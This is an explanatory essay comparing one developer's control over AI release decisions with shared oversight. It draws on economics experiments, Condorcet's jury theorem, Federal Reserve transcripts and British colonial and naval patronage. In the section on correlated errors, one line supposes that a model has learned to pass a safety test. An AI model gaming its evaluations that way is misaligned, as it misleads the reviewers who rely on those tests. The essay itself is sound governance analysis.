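# Who chooses the people who decide about AI: control by one developer compared with shared oversight

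## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Before an AI developer releases a new model, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. A model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, for example, would help companies repair their systems if it were on general sale, but it would also help criminals break into them. Several groups take part in the decision. The managers have a launch date and know what a delay costs, and the directors can overrule them. A safety committee reads the test results and makes a recommendation, outside evaluators run their own tests, and a regulator may have the legal power to forbid the release or only the right to a report. Someone also appointed each of these people, so anyone who wants sound decisions about dangerous models has to settle both who decides and who appoints them.

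Two arrangements mark the ends of a range. Under *concentrated control*, one organisation, or one person within it, appoints the decision-makers and makes the final decisions. Under *distributed oversight*, several parties who do not answer to each other share the power to appoint decision-makers, check them or stop them. The number of people involved is a poor guide to where an arrangement falls in this range. A safety committee of nine is still concentrated control if the chief executive chose all nine and can dismiss them at will. Even a single outside inspector with a veto moves a company some way towards distributed oversight.

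### Five powers

"Controlling" a company can mean any of five things. The most basic is the power to appoint, and the *appointing authority* is whoever can put a person into a deciding or advising post. The power to remove is separate, because the law allows someone to hold one power without the other. *Principal Costs* (Goshen and Squire 2016) gives several examples. If a company has a staggered board, its shareholders can replace each director only every third year unless they have cause. Investors in a private-equity fund cannot replace the managers at all, even though they must leave their money in the fund for ten years or more.

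The power to pay covers salaries, shares and an outside evaluator's next contract. An evaluator whom the developer cannot dismiss during a job may still hope to be hired again.

The other powers are of little use without the power to see the evidence. Besley (2005), in *The New Political Economy*, calls a politician formally accountable if some institution allows action against him for doing a poor job, and really accountable only if the people who would take that action know enough for the sanction to work. A director who gets a two-page summary of four hundred pages of test results can vote, but only on the basis of what the summary's author chose to include.

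The last item is the power to stop a training run, a release or a system already in use. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that AI companies currently both build the systems and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine systems and raise warnings but cannot stop anything. The number of people who must agree to a stop also matters. In their example of a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the pad. A board that votes by majority needs more than half its members to agree before it can stop anything.

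Any of the five can be written into the rules and still fail in practice. *Formal control* is the power written into the rules, and *real control* is the power a person can use when others resist. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss's law-review article on companies that give formal power to outsiders with a public mission, explains how the two come to differ. An AI start-up depends on investors, large technology companies and founders for money, computing power and expert knowledge, so these suppliers have power over the directors that isn't written in any charter. Weiss argues that even outsiders who fully share the public's interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail. The usual example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and he returned within days.

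### Principals, agents and two ways to get a good decision

Economists call a person who acts for someone else an *agent* and the person he acts for a *principal*. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, the political scientist Fearon (2012) says an agent is accountable to a principal if two conditions are met. First, both people understand that the agent has to act in some way on the principal's behalf. Second, formal or informal rules give the principal the power to reward or punish the agent for how he does so. In this sense, employees are accountable to employers, chief executives to boards, and boards to stockholders.

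A release decision does not fit the pattern neatly. The managers are agents of the directors, and the directors are agents of the shareholders. But most of the people whom a dangerous model could harm meet only half of Fearon's test, because they may have a moral claim on the decision though they cannot reward or punish anyone for it. A regulator can act for them, and then the developer has more than one principal, which Fearon names as a further difficulty. Distributed oversight makes that difficulty permanent, since a manager who answers to three bodies can always attend to whichever one sets his pay.

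Principals can get good decisions from agents in two ways. They can select people who would decide well without incentives, or they can arrange rewards and punishments so that even a selfish person decides well. In *The Federalist*, James Madison wanted to do both, first finding rulers with wisdom and virtue and then taking precautions for "keeping them virtuous". The lecture slides *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019) start from this passage.

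One example of selection is a board choosing a head of safety. It appoints an engineer who once resigned rather than approve a faulty product, and expects her to refuse again whether or not anyone is watching.

A board relies on incentives when, for example, it appoints an ordinary manager whose contract says that he loses his bonus and his job if he releases a model despite bad test results and the model does serious harm.

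These remedies address different kinds of ignorance. Besley divides what voters cannot observe about an official into hidden actions, meaning what the official does, and hidden types, meaning the official's honesty or competence. Term limits involve both. A governor in her last permitted term cannot be re-elected, so she has less incentive to please voters. She may follow a private agenda, or she may take hard decisions that voters would have punished. Sensible voters anticipate this and give a last term only to people they think well of, so governors in their last term should be more honest or competent than average.

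*Political Selection* (Besley, 2005) argues that institutions systematically influence who rises to the top, and that this deserves study because leaders matter. Some of the cleanest evidence that they matter comes from Indian villages. India reserves a third of village-council seats for women and picks the places at random, so the economists Chattopadhyay and Duflo could compare otherwise similar councils. Besley reports that in West Bengal the reserved councils built or repaired about 24 drinking-water facilities on average, compared with about 15 for the others; in Rajasthan the figures were 7.3 and 4.7. Women in these villages cared more about water than men did. The result is therefore strong evidence that changing who holds a post changes the decisions, even when the rules stay the same, but it provides little evidence about whether one method of appointment finds abler people.

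Of the two remedies, Fearon leaned towards selection, provided that voters see too little of what politicians do for punishing bad performance to work well, and that candidates differ in ways voters can partly detect. The first condition looks plausible for AI safety, where few outsiders can follow the tests, but the second is less certain.

A threat of dismissal also depends on selection. If every available manager would shirk equally, an investor who fired one would gain nothing and have to search for a replacement, so the manager has no reason to believe the threat. Goshen and Squire argue that the right to dismiss disciplines a company's manager only where a better one might be available. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which some politicians always make an effort and others are opportunists. Where conditions favour incentives,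 the opportunists may keep working hard, though the model also allows outcomes with lasting shirking. Otherwise, nothing fully disciplines the opportunists, and replacement works mainly through selection.

Holding officials to account also has a drawback. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* shows that re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but may also lead officials to pander to public opinion and neglect minorities. If a company or a crowd can remove an overseer at will, the overseer has a reason to tell it what it wants to hear.

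### Conflict costs and competence costs

A bad release decision can come from bad motives or from bad judgement. Goshen and Squire built a theory of corporate law on that distinction. A *conflict cost* is the loss that results when a decision-maker's interests differ from those of the people affected. A *competence cost* is the loss that results when a well-meaning decision-maker misjudges. Each cost includes the expense of guarding against that kind of loss. But if someone spends $100 on monitoring to prevent $50 of misconduct, the waste is a competence cost because the spending was a misjudgement.

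The running example is Don, who is rich and knows nothing about finance. If he picks his own shares, he has no conflict of interest because the money is his, but he will pick badly. So he hires Peggy, an expert, who makes fewer mistakes but may be lazy or dishonest. Don can fire her, but the ignorance that made him hire her also makes him a poor judge of her work. When the portfolio falls behind the market and she tells him that her shares will soon recover, he may keep an incompetent manager or fire an excellent one. Peggy can foresee this, and may protect herself by buying dull shares that are easy to explain to him. If they split the profits, Don may also fire her just before the gains arrive and keep all the profits himself.

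So the person who supervises generates costs too, of both kinds, and moving control from one party to the other lowers some costs and raises others. Goshen and Squire express the trade as a ratio:

delegation substitution rate = (rise in expected costs from managers' control) ÷ (fall in expected costs from investors' control)

Suppose investors hand over one per cent of the control rights to managers. The costs of the investors' own meddling fall by $100, and the costs of managerial misconduct and error rise by $50. The rate is 0.5 ($50 divided by $100), and the company is $50 better off. Investors should keep handing over control until the rate reaches 1. The rate differs between companies, and Goshen and Squire conclude that no structure is good or bad in itself.

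Making decisions as a group creates extra difficulties. No widely held company is run by direct shareholder vote, but the same paper describes a hypothetical Direct Democracy Company, in which thousands of shareholders propose and vote on strategy through a website. Its managers would have no discretion, so they could hardly abuse their position. But the voters would want different things on different timescales, most would hold too small a stake to bother reading, and the company could not show them its confidential plans without revealing those plans to competitors.

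The distinction between the two costs carries over well to AI. Weiss applies it directly to unsafe conduct, which may come from managers who put other things ahead of safety or from managers who honestly fail to spot the danger. Outside guardians should do better than founders on the first count, but they may do worse on the second because they know less about the product. A developer that replaces its founders with disinterested outsiders could cut its conflict costs and still make more bad releases.

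Goshen and Squire's conclusion about leaving companies alone applies poorly to AI. They measure everything by the value of the firm, and they presume that companies choose suitable structures unless there is a market failure. Harm from a model to people who never bought it or invested in it is a standard example of market failure. Such harm also makes sole ownership less reassuring than their account suggests. They hold that a sole proprietor who runs his own business has competence costs but no conflict costs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) finds a loss even in this case, because the owner uses up value on his own enjoyments. With a dangerous model, the larger problem is that a sole owner may have interests sharply opposed to everyone else's, even though he has no partners to quarrel with.

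### The two positions

The first argument for leaving the decision with one organisation is that if one person decides, everybody knows afterwards who is responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who also want outside supervision, still insist on a named owner for each consequential decision, because committees tend to leave nobody clearly responsible. One organisation can also act quickly. If a company learns that its model is helping burglars, it can withdraw the model within an hour, without waiting for a quorum. Its engineers built the model and know its oddities. It also knows the candidates. An employer who has watched someone handle three bad launches has learned things that no appointments panel will get from a CV and an hour's interview.

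Sceptics of shared power add that members of the general public seldom take part. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* notes that participatory design sessions usually attract activists, academics and people who work in public participation, and that community schemes rarely include protection against capture by an articulate minority.

Supporters of shared oversight argue that a company that has spent billions on a model is badly placed to judge whether to shelve it, and that someone who gains nothing from the launch can assess the same test results more impartially. In *We need to democratize AI*, the philosophers Landemore and Tasioulas grant that concentrated power is quick and efficient, but they think it also produces more foolish decisions, and they want decision-makers to have to justify their choices to outsiders. Different parties may also know different things. The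 Cosmos Institute points out that cancer doctors learn how a diagnostic model behaves on a ward by using it there, and no central office has that knowledge beforehand.

The same essay draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities ran themselves, some for centuries. The ones that lasted tended to have overlapping ways of monitoring and enforcing the rules, so one failure did not bring down the rest. Dividing appointments limits failure in a similar way, because a poor judge of people who makes every appointment can fill every post badly, but one who makes only one of four appointments does not affect the other three. This protection exists only to the extent that the overseers are independent and know different things. Four bodies that read the same company summary add little to the protection one would give.

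The strongest evidence on these claims comes from central banks and from the British colonial service and navy, where researchers can compare committees with individuals and one method of appointment with another. The evidence on AI developers and their overseers is limited to a small number of recent cases. Researchers can often establish who held which power in these cases, but they can seldom know what would have happened under a different arrangement.

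## One decider or several: interest-rate committees and the experiments on them

A central bank raises interest rates to hold down inflation and lowers them to support employment. Countries have given this task both to single officials and to committees, so it is a good test of whether several people decide better than one. In Britain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) set the rate alone until May 1997, when a new committee at the Bank of England took over. As with releasing an AI model, the evidence arrives gradually and is partly noise, so the people in charge must keep choosing between acting now and waiting to learn more.

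*Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) cites a 1999 survey in which 79 of 88 central banks used some form of committee. That is weak evidence that committees decide better, since central banks may copy each other. Comparing British inflation before and after 1997 would also be inconclusive, because that year's reform replaced one person with several and also took the decision away from a politician who had to win elections. Either change could have improved the results. Economists therefore built small artificial economies and let students run them, alone and in groups.

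### Students as central bankers

Alan Blinder left his post as vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, thinking that committees are slow to change course. He and John Morgan tested this on Princeton students in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000). Their first experiment involved no economics. A hundred students, in groups of five, drew balls from an electronic urn that started half blue and half red. At some point in the first ten draws the mix shifted to 70:30, and the students had to say which colour had become more common. They started each round with 40 points, earned 60 more for the right colour, and lost one for every draw by which they answered too early or too late. They averaged 83.7 points alone and 86.8 in groups, and named the right colour 84.3% of the time alone and 89.3% in groups.

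For the second experiment, Blinder and Morgan recruited another twenty groups of five, all of whom had taken a course in macroeconomics. Each game lasted twenty "quarters". The computer showed the latest unemployment and inflation figures, and the players chose the interest rate for the next quarter. At a random moment in the first ten quarters, demand in the economy rose or fell for good. Nobody told the players when this happened or in which direction, so they had to spot it among smaller random movements. The score for a quarter was

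100 − 10 × |unemployment − 5| − 10 × |inflation − 2|

A quarter with 6% unemployment and 2.5% inflation therefore scored 85 points. The students lost 10 points each time they changed the interest rate, a penalty meant to discourage needless changes, and they earned 25 cents for each point of their average score.

The students averaged 85.3 points when playing alone and 88.3 when playing in groups, and the groups' scores varied about half as much. The first change in the interest rate went the wrong way in 15.7% of solo games and 9.5% of group games.

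Blinder was surprised that the groups were no slower than individuals. Groups moved 2.30 quarters after the shock on average, compared with 2.45 for individuals, which is no real difference. But these figures measure how much data the players wanted to see before they acted. Blinder and Morgan did not time the discussions, and they were quite certain that groups in the urn game took longer by the clock. An extra hour of talk does almost no harm at a central bank, but it could do a lot at a company that has just learned its model is helping burglars. The experiments therefore do not refute the argument that one organisation can act faster.

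The voting rule hardly mattered. Groups averaged 88.0 points when three of the five could decide and 88.6 when all five had to agree. In the urn game, once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along immediately. Most of these students had never met, and they had no careers at stake. A safety reviewer with a formal veto may find it even harder to hold out against four colleagues she sees every day.

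Lombardelli and colleagues ran a similar game at the London School of Economics, with 170 students in 34 committees of five. The players tried to keep output and inflation on target for ten periods, and in group play a computer set the interest rate at the median of the five votes. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. The gap looks much bigger than at Princeton partly because players lost 40 points for missing a target by one percentage point in London and only 10 at Princeton.

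The London committees did better partly because they were protected against bad players. One wild vote has little effect on a median, and while some students playing alone finished far below zero, only one committee had a negative score in any round (−1.8). But the committees also scored about 13 points more than their own median member later did alone, which outvoting the worst players cannot explain. Lombardelli and colleagues think members also learned from seeing how the others voted. Discussion brought no measurable benefit, as committees that could discuss the decision averaged 67 points and those that voted in silence averaged 69.

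Some of the groups' advantage came from practice, because everyone played alone first. When the London students played alone again in the last four rounds, they averaged 51, so the committees' lead over practised individuals was 17 points rather than 27. At Princeton, solo scores rose by about 3% after the first spell of group play, so much of the three-point gap there may also reflect experience. However, Blinder and Morgan found no sign that the students improved while they were playing alone.

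Judged by the last solo rounds in the London experiment, each committee's best member did about as well alone as the committee had done, and the other four did worse. Lombardelli and colleagues recommend committees because it is hard to know in advance who the best person will be. If the appointing authority could reliably pick the best of the five, it would lose little by letting that person decide alone.

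### Giving the group a leader

The first experiments had no chairman, although every real interest-rate committee has one. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, therefore repeated the Princeton game with 252 students at Berkeley. The students played in groups of four and eight, and about half the groups had a leader. The leader was the student who had scored highest when playing alone, and she controlled the mouse, broke ties and earned double points.

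Groups again beat individuals, by 86.6 points to 81.1, and again they waited for no more data than individuals did. But groups with a leader did no better than groups without one. After Blinder and Morgan adjusted for the members' ability, the difference was less than a fifth of a point. The leaders had outscored the other members of their groups by almost 11 points on average, and this was at least partly skill, since good players tended to stay good when they played alone again. Yet the average ability of the whole group predicted its score better than the leader's ability did. After the same adjustment, groups of eight beat groups of four by 1.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

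This was a mild form of leadership. The student in charge could not overrule a majority, choose the members or dismiss anyone, and Blinder and Morgan point out that a 90-minute session leaves no time for a leader to earn respect. Real chairmen can have much more power than the rules give them. Alan Greenspan nearly dictated the decisions of the Federal Reserve's committee. One statistical study found that the views of Arthur Burns, its chairman in the 1970s, carried about as much weight as those of all the other members combined. At the Bank of England, Governor Mervyn King sometimes let his colleagues outvote him. All three chaired committees that voted, but Burns's committee was much closer to concentrated control than King's.

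### What student experiments cannot show

One formula set every player's pay, so all the players wanted the same thing. In Goshen and Squire's terms, the experiments measure competence costs and leave out conflict costs. They cannot show what happens when one member of a safety committee holds shares that will double in value if the model goes on sale. Leaving out conflict could make committees look better than they are, because real members argue about aims. It could also make them look worse than they are, because real members can stop a self-interested colleague.

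The solo players also had nobody to ask. None of the experiments tested an arrangement in which one person, such as a chief executive, can consult five advisers and then overrule them all. The results from the silent London committees suggest that this might work quite well. Their members seem to have gained from seeing four other opinions, which a single decision-maker can also do. Unlike a committee member in the minority, though, that person can ignore those opinions.

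After every period, the students learned how they had done. But a company that releases a model may wait months for evidence of harm, and one that wrongly holds back a safe model may never find out. Blinder and Morgan add that their groups faced only ordinary decisions and no crises, and that the students were probably more alike than the members of many real committees. No one appointed the students for their judgement, so the experiments provide little evidence about how committee members should be chosen.

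### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 why a group of fallible people can be more reliable than any of them. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is right. Each member must be right more than half the time and must vote for the option they think is right. The members' errors must also be independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority of an odd-sized group is right more often than a single member, and the chance that it is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

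Suppose each member is right 60% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 68.3% for five members and 71.0% for seven. One person who is right 70% of the time would therefore do better than the committee of five but slightly worse than the committee of seven.

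So even a fairly large committee of mediocre judges can be right less often than one good judge, and the case for replacing a capable individual with a committee depends on how capable its members will be. The theorem also implies that when members are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 31.7% of the time. This could happen to a safety committee if the test results mislead most people who read them.

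Independence is the condition that real committees are least likely to meet. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that members share because they rely on the same information or assumptions. For example, five reviewers may all trust a test that the model has learned to pass. Suppose that 30% of the time all five make one shared judgement, which is right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The majority is then right

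0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 68.3% = 65.8%

of the time. Adding members helps less than before. Seven reach only 67.7%, and it takes eleven to beat the one person who is right 70% of the time. However many people join, the group can never be right more than 88% of the time, because the shared judgement is wrong in 12% of all cases.

The Princeton urn game gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. Students playing alone named the right colour 84.3% of the time. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of five such students would have been right 97.0% of the time if their errors were independent, but the real groups were right 89.3% of the time. The simple model above gives that result if the members make one shared judgement about 60% of the time. The students talked to each other and chose when to answer, so this is not a clean test of the theorem. Still, the shortfall is unsurprising, because all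 five watched the same balls come out of the urn, and an unlucky run of red would mislead all of them at once.

Five safety reviewers who read the same test report are in a similar position. An appointing authority can create the same problem by choosing competent people who think alike.

### One signature or two

Under majority voting, wrongly releasing a model and wrongly holding it back count as the same kind of mistake. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz separated the two in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared organisations in which a project needs approval at every level with organisations in which any one of several people can approve it. The first kind accepts fewer bad projects than the second but also rejects more good ones.

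Suppose two reviewers each pass 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a model, 81% of safe models pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of unsafe ones do (0.2 × 0.2). If one approval is enough, a model fails only when both reject it, so 99% of safe models pass (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and 36% of unsafe ones do (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

| Rule | Chance that a safe model passes | Chance that an unsafe model passes |
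|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either reviewer may approve | 99% | 36% |

The reviewers are the same people in each case, so their competence cannot explain the ninefold difference between 4% and 36%. Which rule is best depends on how many models are unsafe and how much harm they do. If 80 out of 100 models are safe, requiring both reviewers to approve holds back 7.2 more safe models than a single reviewer would, and stops 3.2 more unsafe ones. Requiring the second approval is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a safe release does good (7.2 ÷ 3.2). The harm may fall below that threshold for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad recipes, but it is probably far above it for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

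Sah and Stiglitz's distinction also matters when nobody has chosen a rule. If one evaluator rejects a model and the developer can take it to another, the developer in effect needs only one approval out of two. The same thing can happen across an industry. Suppose two developers each have a model with the same dangerous skill, and each requires two signatures to release it. If each developer has a 4% chance of approving its model, the chance that at least one model is released is 7.8%.

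The second signature also loses its value if the reviewers' errors are correlated. If the second reviewer reads the first reviewer's report and always agrees with it, the two pass 20% of unsafe models, the same as one reviewer would. They could do worse than one if each checks less carefully, expecting the other to catch any problem.

### How groups lose information

The usual argument for a varied committee is that its members know different things, but this helps only if they tell each other what they know. Psychologists study whether groups do this with an experiment called a *hidden profile*, in which the facts are divided so that each member's share points to the wrong answer and only the complete set points to the right one.

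Suppose three people must decide whether to release a model. All three know the four good reasons for release. There are also six equally good reasons against, but each person knows only two of them, and the others don't know those two. So each person arrives at the meeting knowing four reasons for and two against, and favours release. If they shared everything they knew, they would find six reasons against and four for. But because they already agree, they may spend the meeting discussing the four reasons they all know and then approve the release unanimously.

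Real groups often do something like this. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were also about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Meeting in person rather than through a computer made no difference. Groups decided better when facts known to only one member took up a larger share of the discussion.

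Experimenters make hidden-profile tasks hard on purpose by arranging the facts so that everyone starts out wrong. Real committees will not always face such a split, so the figure of eight does not measure how often they fail. Even so, the finding weakens the usual case for shared oversight, because a security expert and a lawyer who sit on a board with a doctor may not learn what the doctor knows.

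It also helps to explain why discussion made so little difference in the London experiment. The students all saw the same figures, so they had no private facts to share, and their votes already showed what each of them made of the figures. Earlier work reviewed by Lombardelli and colleagues suggests that how a discussion begins matters. In experiments from 1971, the groups that did best on complex tasks were often those that agreed least at the start. A 1972 study of American foreign policy found that a close-knit group with a strong leader could take decisions that most of its members disagreed with. One sensible precaution is for each member of a safety committee to write down her view, and the facts behind it, before the chairman gives his.

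### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Outsiders may want to read what a committee said, both to judge its members and to make them take more care. The Federal Reserve provided an unusual test of how publishing the record affects the discussion. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, consists of seven governors and the presidents of twelve regional banks. The staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and the members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, as a congressman who disliked the bank's secrecy put pressure on it, most members learned that the archives held typed copies of all the discussions. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, with a five-year delay.

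Researchers can therefore compare what the members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said afterwards. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He argued that members needed to be free to try out half-formed ideas. The case for publication was that people prepare better when others will judge their work.

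Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found evidence for both views. They used a computer program to sort each speaker's words into topics, and compared the four years before the change with the four years after. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members describe the state of the economy, usually from prepared material. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond.

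After the change, members used about 53% more numbers in the first part. In the second part they spoke more words but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions, which suggests they were reading prepared remarks and reacting less to each other.

The economy and the fashions in economics also changed in those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones in the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to make, so they should react more strongly to the prospect of publication. Relative to their experienced colleagues, they used more numbers than before in the first part of the meeting and covered a wider range of topics. In the second part, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent.

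So the same people seem to have prepared more and disagreed less. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015), in *Greater transparency at the Fed*, a summary for the London School of Economics, called the resulting debate better informed but sterile. To judge which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members, especially Greenspan, took up the topics a speaker had raised. The newer members became more influential by this measure, and the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation mattered at least as much as the loss from conformity.

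The jury theorem shows how this could be true. If five independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. Now suppose that publication makes them more timid, so that 30% of the time they all adopt one shared judgement, but better preparation makes each of them right 62% of the time. The majority is then right 68.8% of the time, so a small gain in individual accuracy can make up for quite a lot of conformity.

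It is still unknown whether the gain was large enough at the Federal Reserve. Quoting more figures is a sign of preparation, but a member can misunderstand the figures, and colleagues may take up a topic without learning anything useful from it. Hansen and colleagues studied what the members said and did not test whether the interest rates they chose were any better. The two parts of the meeting suggest a compromise for an AI safety committee, though nobody has tried it there. The committee could publish each member's written analysis of the test results, where preparation should help most, and keep the discussion that follows private.

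## Who picks the officials: British colonial governors and naval officers

The student experiments showed that a group's results depend heavily on how able its members are, but they did not show how to find able members. The British state has a long record of selecting officials. For most of its history, a single minister chose the governors of the colonies, and the heads of the navy decided which officers became captains. Historians call this power to fill posts at one's own discretion *patronage*, and it is a nearly pure example of concentrated control over appointments.

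Supporters of patronage argue that the patron knows the candidates, while critics argue that he will give the jobs to his friends. The economist Guo Xu studied colonial governors and found that patronage did harm. In a later study with Joachim Voth, he found that it did good in the navy.

### The minister and his governors

A colonial governor controlled the colony's public money, and in some colonies he could make laws by proclamation. London was too far away to supervise him closely. He served for six years and reported to the Secretary of State for the Colonies, who typically held office for about three. Until 1930, the minister chose the governors himself.

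Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, assembled the records of all 456 governors who served in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. He counted a governor as connected to the minister if both were hereditary aristocrats, both had gone to Eton, both had gone to Oxford or Cambridge, or the two were related by blood, meaning at most sixteen steps apart in the family tree (the distance between seventh cousins). Xu needed only that connected pairs were more likely to know each other than other pairs. The measure is imprecise, since many seventh cousins never meet, but imprecision usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

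Xu compared each governor with himself rather than with other governors, because Etonians may have been abler or lazier than the rest. For example, an Old Etonian might take up his post under a minister from the same school, then lose that connection when a cabinet reshuffle brought in a minister from another school. His talents would be the same under both ministers. About a fifth of the governors gained or lost a connection in this way.

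Before 1930, a governor's salary was about 13% higher when he had a connection to the minister. Each colony paid a fixed salary, so the extra money came from moves to larger colonies. Connected governors also did worse work. In the years when he had a connection, the same governor in the same colony raised about 4% less revenue, spent about 9% less on collecting taxes and 11% less on public works, and was more likely to exempt some imports from duty. British newspapers reported unrest in his colony more often, and he was less likely to receive one of the highest honours.

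Revenue measures how well governors met the ministry's expectation that colonies pay their own way. Taxpayers may have wanted something else, and Xu takes no position on whether lower revenue was bad for them. However, he notes that the import exemptions mainly helped local elites, and the reports of unrest do not suggest that the population was grateful.

### What changed in 1930

In 1930, an official committee under the civil servant Warren Fisher criticised the system, in which the minister's private secretary selected the candidates. A new appointments board took over this work, with a chairman and two members nominated by the independent Civil Service Commission. The minister still formally made the final appointments, but he lost much of his real control because other people now ran the search and the interviews.

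After the reform, connected governors no longer got better-paid posts or raised less revenue than unconnected ones. Other events after 1930, including a depression and a world war, affected both groups, so they cannot easily explain why the gap between them closed. School ties may also have been losing their value in British life generally, but Xu got nearly the same result for salaries after allowing for a steady decline of that sort.

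It is less clear whether the minister also chose worse people. The 4% loss of revenue comes from comparing each governor with himself, so it measures effort rather than the quality of the choice. Xu found some signs of poor choices. Before 1930, the governors who were best at raising revenue were no more likely than others to get the colonies where the most revenue could be raised, but after 1930 they were more likely to get them.

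He also used the six-year limit on a governor's term. When a post fell vacant, the obvious candidates were governors whose own terms were ending, and in some years more of them happened to have a connection to the minister. Colonies with a vacancy in such a year were more likely to get a connected governor, and their revenue then grew more slowly. The size of this effect is too uncertain to rely on. *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu 2019) found that countries which had more patronage governors are still worse at raising taxes. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of governors with themselves, because the effect has to be traced through eighty years and the end of an empire.

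### Relatives in the Royal Navy

The navy relied on family connections at least as openly as the Colonial Office. A boy usually went to sea at about 10 or 12, often under a captain who knew his family. After six years he could take an examination before a panel of captains, and if he passed he could become a lieutenant. His most important promotion was to post-captain, which put him in line to command a larger warship. After that he rose by seniority. The Admiralty in London had to confirm every post-captain, so its two leading figures, the First Lord of the Admiralty and the Admiral of the Fleet, had great power over who was promoted.

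Horatio Nelson first went to sea on a ship that his uncle commanded. His uncle also presided over the panel that passed him as a lieutenant, and Nelson was a post-captain at 21. Historians disagree about how much he owed to his uncle, as Monash University's *The Royal Navy and the Examination for Lieutenant* explains. Nelson's career alone proves little about patronage, because few people write biographies of well-connected officers who failed.

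In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu (2019) followed 5,848 officers who served between 1690 and 1849. They called an officer connected if he was within sixteen steps of either of the two men at the top, and 562 officers were connected at some point. They measured an officer's success by adding up the enemy ships he captured or sank and the battles he took part in.

Before their promotion, officers who became post-captains while a relative held top office had done no better than others who were promoted. Afterwards they had about 0.13 more successes a year than the others, when the average was 0.18. The gap remained after the relative left office, so further favours from him don't fully explain it.

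Relatives might still have got better ships, so Voth and Xu looked at 172 fights between one British ship and one enemy ship, most of which began with a chance meeting at sea. The British won 115 and lost 16, and the rest were inconclusive. Officers who had been promoted by an Admiralty they had connections to won about 20 percentage points more often than the others, and about 23 points more often when Voth and Xu adjusted for experience and the number of guns on each side. They lost about as often as other officers, but fewer of their fights ended without a winner. Voth and Xu attribute this to "fighting spirit", a greater willingness to chase an enemy who was trying to escape.

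The most convincing comparison is between two groups of officers who all had a relative at the top. In one group, the relative promoted the officer. In the other, the relative passed him over and someone else promoted him later. The officers whose relatives had passed them over did worse as captains, so the men at the top seem to have known which of their relatives not to promote.

Skill may also run in families. Voth and Xu (2025), in *Legacy on Deck*, report that officers' sons inherited traits that predicted success in battle, although these traits are facial features, which makes the finding hard to interpret. Inherited skill could explain part of the connected captains' success, but it does not easily explain why they had done no better before promotion, or why relatives who were promoted early did better than those who were not.

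### What an admiral knows about his nephew

Voth and Xu explain their results with a model in which a patron treats a relative differently because he knows more about him and may want to do him a favour.

Suppose that officers' ability averages 50 on some scale, and that an officer the admiral does not know has a fighting record worth 80. The admiral cannot tell whether the officer is very good or was lucky, so he estimates his ability at 65, halfway between the record and the average. If his nephew has the same record, the admiral has heard the story behind each fight and knows that the nephew's ability is 80. The same knowledge hurts a nephew with a record of 40. The admiral would estimate a stranger with that record at 45, since the stranger may have had bad luck, but he knows that his nephew's ability is 40.

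An admiral who cares only about ability will therefore respond more strongly to a relative's record, good or bad. The navy's promotions followed this pattern. One more success raised an unconnected officer's chance of promotion in a given year by about 4 percentage points, and a connected officer's by about 10. Losing a ship reduced a connected officer's chances about twice as much as an unconnected officer's, whereas simple favouritism would have softened the penalty for relatives.

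Now suppose that the admiral gives his nephew 10 extra points for being family. If the nephew and a stranger both have a record of 40, the nephew counts as 50 and the stranger as 45, so the nephew gets the ship. Without the bonus, the nephew needs a record above 50 to beat a stranger with the same record. With it, he needs only

record + 10 > ½ × record + 25, so record > 30.

A bias of 10 points lowers the bar for captains by 20 points, so the navy gets some with abilities between 30 and 50 whom an unbiased admiral would have rejected.

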